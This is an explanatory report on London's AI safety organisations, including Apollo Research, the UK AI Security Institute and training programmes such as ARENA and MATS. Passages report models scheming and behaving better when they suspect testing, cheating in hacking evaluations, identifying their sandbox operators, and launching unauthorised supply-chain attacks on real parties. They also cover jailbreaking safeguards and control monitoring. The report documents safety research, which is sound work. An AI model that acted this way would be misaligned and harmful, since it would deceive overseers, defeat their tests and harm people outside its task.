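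Safety researchers were therefore a little under a third of Anthropic's London staff. The company has taken a new office of 158,000 square feet with space for 800 people. It seems unlikely to keep the same proportion when the office is full, which would mean about 240 safety researchers, one of the largest groups anywhere. Anthropic says it will expand research, safety and commercial work together, without giving a number for each, and much of the case for the move concerns customers. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to 158,000 square feet* (2026) links the move to European demand for Claude, the company's model. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* describes British bank bosses seeking contact with the company because its newest models worried them.

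Safety played some part in Anthropic's choice of London. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* quotes a statement by Pip White, who runs the company's business in the region, that named British institutions that understand the stakes of AI safety as one attraction, along with skilled staff and ambitious companies. British officials had also courted Anthropic after its relations with the American government became tense.

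OpenAI has taken 88,500 square feet in King's Cross, with room for more than 500 people. As with Anthropic's new building, this figure is the office's capacity, not a count of staff, and it doesn't show how many will work on safety. Most could be product engineers and salespeople.

These offices are close to Google DeepMind's, so a safety researcher can now change employer without moving house, which was hard to do outside the Bay Area in 2022. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that the American companies' expansion is squeezing British start-ups. It may also hurt small safety organisations, which recruit many of the same engineers and can rarely match the pay.

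### Apollo Research and Conjecture

Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues started in London in 2023, tests whether AI models will scheme, meaning pursue a goal of their own while hiding it from the people in charge. In a typical test, researchers give a model a task, a reason to deceive and an opportunity to do so, then record what it does. Philanthropic grants, including some from Open Philanthropy, supported Apollo's early work. Apollo has also tested models for the companies that build them.

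In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published the results of an attempt to train scheming out of two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. They taught the models a short set of rules against covert action and trained them to reason about those rules before acting. Across more than 180 test settings, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

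The improvement is large, but some of it may occur only because the models suspect they are being tested, in which case they might behave worse with real customers. After the training, the models' written reasoning more often included remarks that they were probably in a test. When the researchers strengthened that belief, covert actions became rarer, and when they weakened it, covert actions became more common. The researchers could discover this only because they could read the models' reasoning, so Apollo's methods depend on the same transparency that Shah's team wants to protect.

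Apollo was still hiring support staff for its researchers in London in March 2026. One advertisement, ResumeGeni's *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2026), is for someone to build tools that can search thousands of test runs at once and find the interesting ones. It also covers software for monitoring and controlling Apollo's own use of language models. Testing now involves as much engineering as science because nobody can read that many transcripts.

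Connor Leahy started Conjecture in London with two partners in 2022. He had earlier helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models. Conjecture had private investors and hoped to fund alignment research by selling products. Its researchers first studied the internal workings of language models. In 2023 the company turned to what it called cognitive emulation, an approach to building AI systems that have known limits and reason in steps a person can follow and check. This was an alternative to the large, opaque models made by DeepMind and its rivals, whose spending a small company had little chance of matching. Leahy has since become better known as a campaigner against the development of superintelligence.

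### A London team in a Californian company

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View the year before. *谷歌AI重组* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, draws on the Financial Times and describes the return of decisions about AI from London to Silicon Valley as the core of the reorganisation. A friend of Hassabis told the newspaper that Hassabis was relieved, partly because he wouldn't have to move to the United States.

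The new leadership wanted DeepMind to move faster. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of employees in April that the lab must do so to catch up with its rivals.

Shah told Wiblin that the whole company has to produce a single set of model weights, which must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once. A change that makes the model safer may unexpectedly damage its performance on something else, so researchers who want to make such a change have to work closely with the people responsible for the rest of the model. The London team could do without that contact when it wrote mostly about hypothetical future systems. Now that it wants its methods used in Gemini itself, its distance from Mountain View is probably a bigger problem.

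However, Shah and Farquhar named London alongside San Francisco as one of the two best places for their team only weeks before the reorganisation, and they know better than outsiders where their colleagues work. The main advantages of working inside a company are access to its best models, knowledge of how it trained them and a great deal of computing power, and these don't depend on the city.

The best reason for a company to keep a safety team in London is to hire capable researchers who don't want to live in California or can't get a visa. In early 2025 Shah estimated that a modest percentage increase in his staff would be about ten times as useful as the same percentage increase in computing power. If that is even roughly right, access to these researchers is worth some inconvenience. London also puts the team near the government's testing group, which will keep its access to OpenAI's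 and Anthropic's models before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Shah's team has worked with this group to study the monitoring of AI agents, and some of the team's former members work there.

Being based in London probably doesn't give a team more independence. Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. The team appears to be separate from Shah's, but the decision shows how easily a parent company can rearrange safety work, wherever the staff live.

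Hassabis and Legg still have a public platform in the new DeepMind Institute, which they lead with the Google executive James Manyika. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. When it opened in September, Legg warned that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety. The institute also published Shah and Dragan's frank criticism of GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's model, but criticising a Gemini release as frankly would take more independence.

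## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research organisation in central London. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. AISI also funds safety research and advises ministers. It can't compel a company to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release.

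### Four names in two years

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses. The taskforce's job was to help Britain build and use these models, including in public services, and to make them safe. Ministers compared it to the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, which was a small team with its own budget and the prime minister's attention.

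The taskforce soon shifted its focus to safety. A Downing Street meeting on 24 May between Sunak, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may well explain the change. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, traces the institute's origin to this meeting, but the government had already announced the taskforce a month earlier. Sunak recalls that the pace of progress surprised even the three executives. In June he appointed a new chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about a race to build AGI. By September the team was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main job was to measure the risks of the most capable models.

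That November, Sunak made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. It would test advanced models, carry out basic safety research and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. Other civil servants in the technology department kept the job of bringing AI into public services. The institute's early plans covered harms to society, including bias and misinformation, as well as catastrophes.

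Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on threats to national security and on crime, and a new joint team with the Home Office would study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected to the exclusion of bias.

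The new name could also have meant less work on loss of control, which few people would think of as a security problem. But in a letter about the institute that year, Kyle wrote that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from malicious people who misuse them. The institute's later work was consistent with this. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a test of whether models can copy themselves to other computers (April 2025), tools for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI agents (October 2025) and a study of how chatbots change people's political opinions (December 2025). In early 2026 the institute even measured how much AI helps people with ordinary tasks at work. The institute did lose its bias research, but it had published little on the subject before the change.

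### Money, staff and pay

The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and divided the department's functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it more specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

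That office also houses an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The taskforce aims to use AI to improve public services and economic growth. The institute is now closer to the prime minister than before, and it again sits beside people whose job is to promote AI, much as in the original taskforce of 2023.

By May 2026 the government had committed £360 million to the institute, according to The Star, up from an initial £100 million. The Star compares this with about $10 million for the institute's American counterpart, but the American figure covers only 2026, while the British one covers several years. Even a quarter of the British total, about $120 million, would be twelve times the American budget.

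In October 2026 ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute, a third of its previous total. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the increase as part of a package in that month's Budget, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. How much the increase adds each year depends on how many years the money has to last.

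The institute hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. It now says it has over 100, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is more than Anthropic's London safety team had in April 2026. Not all of the technical staff do research, but the institute is one of the largest employers in AI safety outside California.

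Institute staff below the most senior posts can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). That is in the lower half of the range that Google DeepMind advertised for a safety engineer in the United States, and company employees usually also receive shares. Many of the institute's staff have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The government splits technical pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which lets it pay engineers more than ordinary civil servants. It also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension.

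Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas. Its rules for other jobs are stricter and favour British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and people already settled in Britain. Some jobs also require security vetting. The common levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. An American researcher can therefore take a technical job but may have to live in Britain for years before seeing the most sensitive work.

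In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, to be near the American companies and recruit from the same pool of engineers. Its careers page now offers places only in London and in government offices in six other British towns and cities, so the San Francisco office doesn't seem central to its recruitment. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist from Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

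### Testing a model, from access to results

The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic announced the model that month but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

The institute can test a company's model only if the company agrees. It has written agreements with several developers, but these are voluntary and not required by law. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. Outsiders often don't know which models the institute has. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to list them, saying that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received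 both Mythos and its sister model Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Testers then measure what the model can do. For Mythos Preview, the published tests were of hacking. Some were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately insecure system to find a hidden piece of text. A harder test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, but the result was important because no model had finished the test before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

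Results like these depend on how much computing power the testers allow. An agent with more computing power can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. The institute found that raising the usual limits changed both the models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A test that allows little computing power may therefore make a model look safer than it would be if a well-funded attacker used it.

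The AI Security Institute tests models for abilities other than hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models write laboratory instructions in chemistry and biology, which the institute compares with the work of people with doctorates. Other tests check whether models can complete simplified versions of the tasks involved in AI research or in copying themselves across computers. The institute has also tested whether recent models would sabotage safety research given the chance.

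Davies's team attacks the safeguards that make AI models refuse dangerous requests. When a New York Times reporter visited, four experts were asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested.

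Testers read the transcripts, often with the help of software, to check how the model got its score. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Testers also have to consider whether the model knew it was being tested, the problem that made Apollo's results hard to interpret. In one trial the institute put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute and one of the operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

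The developer sees the findings and can use them to repair the model. Davies says companies usually try to fix a fault and then report back, but a company that disagrees with a finding can still release its model. The institute published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement. On 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. The institute shares much of its other research only with some government agencies and companies.

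The institute's tests can be dangerous. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A later investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The institute has since strengthened the security of its testing environment and says more work remains. It deserves credit for its openness about the incident, but it failed to contain a model even though it tests whether companies can contain theirs.

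The institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test models with downloadable weights. In 2026 it found that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart.

### Inspect and the Alignment Project

The institute built much of this testing on Inspect, a software framework it publicly released in April 2024. To set up a test in Inspect, a researcher supplies tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure may be a single question, a long conversation or a session in which the model can run commands and use other tools. The scoring method may compare the answer with a known solution or use another model to judge it.

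Without a common framework, each group would have to write its own code for running tests, and small differences in that code could change the scores. With Inspect, a researcher elsewhere can run the same test on a different model. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes. A program called Inspect Scout helps researchers analyse transcripts, and another called optstop saves computing power by ending a test once its result is precise enough.

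The institute also funds external research. In October 2024 it invited applications for seed grants to study how to make society more resilient to AI. This scheme apparently supports Adel Bibi's project at Oxford. In July 2025 the institute started a larger programme, the Alignment Project, with £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud-computing division offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

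By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, and the institute had announced its first 60 projects. If the whole sum went to those projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two. That is small compared with the budget of an AI company's safety team, but it can determine whether a university group is able to pursue a line of research, and the researchers don't have to move to London or Berkeley to receive it.

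### Geoffrey Irving on working in government

Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind at the end of 2023 to become a research director at the institute, and later became its chief scientist. He expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, because he thought most of the safety work he cared about belonged in companies. In *Reflections on AISI* he writes that he was wrong. Some research, such as training a model at full scale or studying all the internal workings of the newest model, does need a company's resources. But Irving thinks that company safety teams concentrate too much on this work, partly out of groupthink, and try only a narrow range of approaches, which leaves others for independent researchers to try.

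He also says the institute's work on a threat depends on how far developers have already addressed it. Developers agree that people might misuse models to make biological weapons, and they have built defences, so the institute can test those defences by attacking them. When the institute began research on controlling AI agents that might act against their operators, no developer had any protection, so its researchers had to build defences and then try to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed monitoring systems of this type. Alignment is harder still, and Irving doesn't think any single approach is likely to succeed.

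In his first days at the institute, Irving helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He says bureaucratic obstacles have in many ways decreased, because good results persuade officials to allow more freedom. The opposite happened at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Irving's essay also invites readers to apply for his job, so he had a reason to be positive, but the institute's growth makes his account believable.

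He has nevertheless left. He was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research there. Jade Leung then stepped down as the institute's full-time chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce on security. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, in California. Neither left in protest, but the institute had relied heavily on both. Its directors are now Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and Hogarth was still chair in May.

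### Access without legal powers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models.

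The reason became clearer later that month. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first and noted that the companies were American. In October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Stan reports that when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about such things.

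The dispute revived an old argument about the institute's powers. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and artists' rights, said that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The campaign group ControlAI wants a statutory regulator to license the developers of the most powerful models, and says the government has already promised to give the institute a legal basis. The chair of the House of Commons science committee has also asked ministers whether voluntary commitments are still enough, in a letter published after a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

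The government points out that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release, around the time of the dispute over Mythos 5.1. According to Westminster Brief, the government has maintained that Britain's existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields and draw on the institute's findings. Under this arrangement, developers of general models have no dedicated regulator.

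A law would help less with access than its supporters suggest. Britain could ban domestic sales of untested models, but Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so such a ban wouldn't have applied. Parliament also couldn't overrule an American export ban. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious".

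Compulsory powers would be more useful for models that companies do want to sell in Britain. The institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. A law could require that information, along with prompt reports of accidents, and could stop a company from ignoring a serious finding.

The institute also has a reason to be gentle with companies because it depends on their goodwill, and personal links between the two sides add to the suspicion that it is. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the government, before the company's value rose from about $4 billion to as much as $900 billion. Sunak has since become an adviser to Anthropic. According to advice published by the UK government, his earlier dealings with the company were limited, and there is no suggestion that he made any decision in office in expectation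 of the job.

Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also joined Anthropic as a lobbyist. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked whether ministers would review the rules on such moves. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, separately complained that the institute took almost two months to answer a request to meet his committee, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

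The institute's publications are the best evidence that it hasn't become too friendly with AI companies. On 28 September, while its access to American models was in doubt, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute afraid of offending OpenAI probably would not have published that finding then. Still, outsiders can judge only the results it chooses to publish.

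### The letter of November 2026

In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers, though the investigation was continuing. On 29 November the institute's directors sent him a four-page letter about the growing risks. At his request, they published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

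The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Companies already use their models to help make the next ones, and the directors thought the fully automatic version had come "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

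Part of the evidence came from the institute's hacking tests. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of the tasks models could complete alone had once doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks about 2.8 times as long after a year, compared with about 5.3 times for doubling every five months. The tests covered a narrow set of tasks, and skill at hacking is only indirect evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. But the trend supports the directors' more modest point that there may be little time to improve oversight.

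Burnham presented the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and called for international agreement that people must always keep control of AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. Under his proposal, people could tell when an AI system was going wrong and intervene, developers would report risks and incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage the dangers. Governments would also keep the technology out of the hands of "bad actors". He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

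Burnham also told the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries that want to test frontier models. He admitted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He had already spoken to Amodei and Hassabis and planned to call Altman. He asked their companies to be open about their work and to accept the institute's help with independent testing, but he did not announce a law that would require them to.

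## London's training programmes and shared offices

A software engineer in London who wants to move into AI safety can take an introductory course with BlueDot Impact, spend five weeks learning research engineering at ARENA, write a first paper at LASR Labs, Pivotal or MATS, and then apply to the AI Security Institute or Apollo Research. Small nonprofits run these programmes. ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal work from a shared office in Shoreditch, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA).

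Few people take every step in order. Of the 26 who finished ARENA's course in June 2026, eight had already worked or held a fellowship in AI safety.

### From a first course to a first paper

BlueDot Impact teaches newcomers the main arguments and research areas. It also helps them with the next step. In spring 2026, for example, it and Pivotal held an online session on what strong fellowship applicants look like. Arcadia Impact, another London nonprofit, runs events for students and young professionals who haven't yet come across the arguments about AI risk. It has also run an office for people working on a wider range of causes, most of whom come as individuals.

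ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, expects participants to program well already, and applicants must pass a coding test and an interview. The course starts with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and evaluations, working through exercises in pairs. In the evaluations week they learn to use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software. They finish with a small project of their own.

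ARENA had 571 applications for its course in May and June 2026, compared with about 370 for January's. Participants rated their skill at evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They guessed that learning all the material alone would have taken them almost ten weeks, though one said the main benefit was the structure and motivation, not the speed. The evaluations week was the least popular, although the institute and Apollo, both in London, mostly do evaluations. Only one participant in 26 liked that week best, and on average participants thought they could have learned its content alone in about nine days.

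Participants in LASR Labs, a project of Arcadia Impact, spend a week criticising possible projects and then form teams of three or four. Each team must write and submit a paper within 12 weeks. The supervisors usually come from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Apollo or a British university. According to LASR Labs, all five papers from 2024 were accepted to workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2025, three papers were accepted to the main conference, which is much harder to get into.

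*Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) advertised pay of £11,000 for the round that began in July 2026. LASR Labs has raised this to £15,000 for the round that begins in January 2027, plus food, flights and help with a visa.

Pivotal takes both policy and technical researchers and gives each fellow an outside mentor. Pivotal says it had 129 alumni by spring 2026 and typically accepts about 3% of applicants. Its fellowship has lasted nine weeks, which is short for a research project, and about 70% of recent fellows stayed on with extra funding. Tobias H has since announced a 15-week programme starting in January 2027.

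### The London Initiative for Safe AI

LISA opened in September 2023. Its founding team, including Fox and Brozowski, thought people most needed help after their training. Many strong graduates of MATS or of relevant doctorates couldn't find a job in AI safety, and those who carried on alone had nobody nearby to question their ideas. They also lost time setting up legal structures to receive grants.

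LISA provides desks, meals, meeting rooms and help with immigration. It also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, which means receiving and managing grants for groups that are not legal entities. Long-term residents pay according to their circumstances. An advisory board drawn largely from the tenants helps decide whom to admit, based on research ability, fit with LISA's mission and "cultural fit". This keeps the office focused, but it also gives existing tenants influence over who joins them.

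Apollo, BlueDot and a small research company called Leap Labs were among LISA's first tenants. By 2026 LISA also housed researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

ARENA's participants rated the value of working at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average. Many mentioned lunch and dinner, when they could ask researchers from other groups about their work. Two entered hiring processes as a direct result of their five weeks there. None of the participants took the same course in an ordinary office, so the ratings don't show how much of the benefit came from LISA and how much from ARENA. Earlier, in 2024, 17% of the MATS researchers who had signed up for desks at LISA rarely or never used them.

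The office is now crowded. Four of ARENA's participants said congestion affected their concentration, and LISA has installed a turnstile. Pivotal planned to have about 25 fellows there in August 2026, plus at least 20 on a new fellowship in defences against biological threats. LASR's summer teams and the permanent tenants were there too, so LISA was probably serving well over 50 people at once.

LISA's income is harder to establish, and any figure for its 2026 budget would be a guess. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists three grants totalling about £2.5 million: £640,000 over two years for the shared office, £563,600 in July 2024 and £1,268,000 in March 2025. Converted to dollars, the 2025 grant would have covered about 15 months of rent, food and contractors at Lightcone's old office in Berkeley, but it has no stated period. Open Charities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*,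 a copy of LISA's entry in the charity register, gives no income.

LISA depends on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) more than its fee income suggests. In 2024 LISA invoiced MATS's researchers individually, but most of them were funded by grants from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, so some of the fees came indirectly from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also supports ARENA, and Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 to LASR. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding training, LISA would lose its main known grants and probably several of its paying tenants at once.

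LISA, London's main shared office, also has close ties to Berkeley and is partly an extension of the network there. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, co-founded LISA and is one of its trustees, and he also advises Pivotal, according to MATS. Another trustee, Adam Gleave, is from FAR AI, whose shared office in Berkeley also hosts MATS researchers.

### MATS in Berkeley and London

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and was independent by summer 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, who worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight (*MATS's Summer 2022*). The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, according to an unsigned MATS analysis of the selection process.

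Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and deal with problems that delay the work. After 10 to 12 weeks, many have promising results but no paper, so MATS offers an extension for finishing the work.

MATS established itself in London through this extension. The round that ran from April to July 2024 had 36 researchers, up from 26 in the previous one. MATS reports that 45% worked at LISA, 11% in Berkeley and 45% remotely. One reason more of them worked in London than in Berkeley was that foreigners could get permission to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, while the United States typically limited such visits to three. But even researchers who lived in America tended to prefer working from home to joining the Berkeley office.

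MATS now runs its main programme in both Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, most of the 120 fellows were in Berkeley, so fewer than 60 were in London or working remotely. MATS doesn't give an exact split. According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, only a few mentors live in Britain, and London is also a fallback for people who can't get an American visa. That fallback is limited because MATS arranges visas for Berkeley but not for London.

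### Where the alumni go

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the broadest study of these programmes, covers 647 current and former fellows of nine fellowships. Clay found them by searching LinkedIn for profiles that listed one of the fellowships. The largest groups came from MATS (218) and GovAI (118), and 67 came from Pivotal.

Clay estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Another 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked outside the safety teams at frontier AI companies. More than a fifth had done at least two fellowships, and 11% had done another after the one in question, which Clay thought inefficient. A commenter replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three. This seems fair, but some people may also do a second fellowship because no job is available, and LinkedIn profiles don't show which reason applies.

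The 80% figure is rough. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who counted. People who left the field have less reason to advertise an old fellowship, and current fellows count as working in the field almost by definition. The study also covers fellowships in several countries, so it can't show how many people found jobs in London.

The programmes' own figures are similarly encouraging at first sight.

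| Source | People covered | Result | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | Alumni of the first four cohorts | 78% doing alignment research, including 29% independently | 72 (46%) |
| MATS, late 2024 | Spring 2024 extension | 61% working full-time on AI safety | 18 of 36 |
| MATS, autumn 2025 | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% working in AI safety or security | Not stated |
| MATS, late 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% working in alignment, transparency or security | Not stated |
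| LASR Labs, 2026 | Earlier cohorts | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Not stated |
| ARENA, February 2026 | January course | 4 in hiring processes, 24 applying or planning to apply | All 29 |
| ARENA, June 2026 | May–June course | 6 with full-time jobs lined up | All 26 |

Self-selection could change these results a lot, because people with good news are more likely to answer. In the 2024 survey, 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they were doing alignment research. The true share is presumably between 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90%, if they had all stayed.

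MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. According to the unsigned analysis, engaged and successful alumni dominate the sample, so the results are an upper bound. Almost a third of the respondents whose cohort could be identified had joined that summer's programme or its extension, so they had had little time to leave the field. MATS's more recent percentages may be more reliable, because it said in 2024 that it had begun looking up where each of its alumni worked, mostly from public information, which would reduce its dependence on replies.

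ARENA avoids missing replies by surveying everyone on the last day, but that is too early to learn much about jobs. All six people with jobs lined up in June 2026 had received their offers before the course started, so the course can't have led to those offers, although it may have made the six better at the work.

The phrase "working in AI safety" also covers very different situations. Among the 18 extension researchers who replied in late 2024, about six were doing independent research and four were studying for doctorates. Three were unemployed five months after the programme. MATS gives the share with jobs at safety organisations as 6% (one person) in its summary and about 17% (three people) later in the same document. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. About three-quarters of the cohort had published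 their research in some form.

None of these figures shows what the same people would have done without a fellowship. Clay calls this the most important open question and has asked for help in answering it. Programmes that accept 3% to 5% of applicants choose people who already have good prospects. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but that figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and respondents were judging a programme that had paid them.

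### Too many trainees for London?

A common complaint is that these programmes train more people than London's employers can hire. The numbers mostly support this. ARENA's two courses and Pivotal's summer fellowship had places for about 80 people in 2026, not counting LASR, MATS or GovAI. The AI Security Institute added roughly 70 technical staff in the two and a half years after May 2024, and Anthropic had about 60 safety researchers in London in April 2026. Both employers also hire experienced people who never took a fellowship.

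The comparison exaggerates the surplus somewhat. Some people attend two programmes in a year, and others return to a doctorate or a job in another country. London employers also have to replace staff who leave, but they would still need to hire very rapidly to employ most of each year's trainees directly.

Many AI safety organisations say they can't find the people they need. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with job-seekers, managers and recruiters, describes one post that attracted 670 applications. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. Yet jobs stayed open for months, partly because some organisations would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

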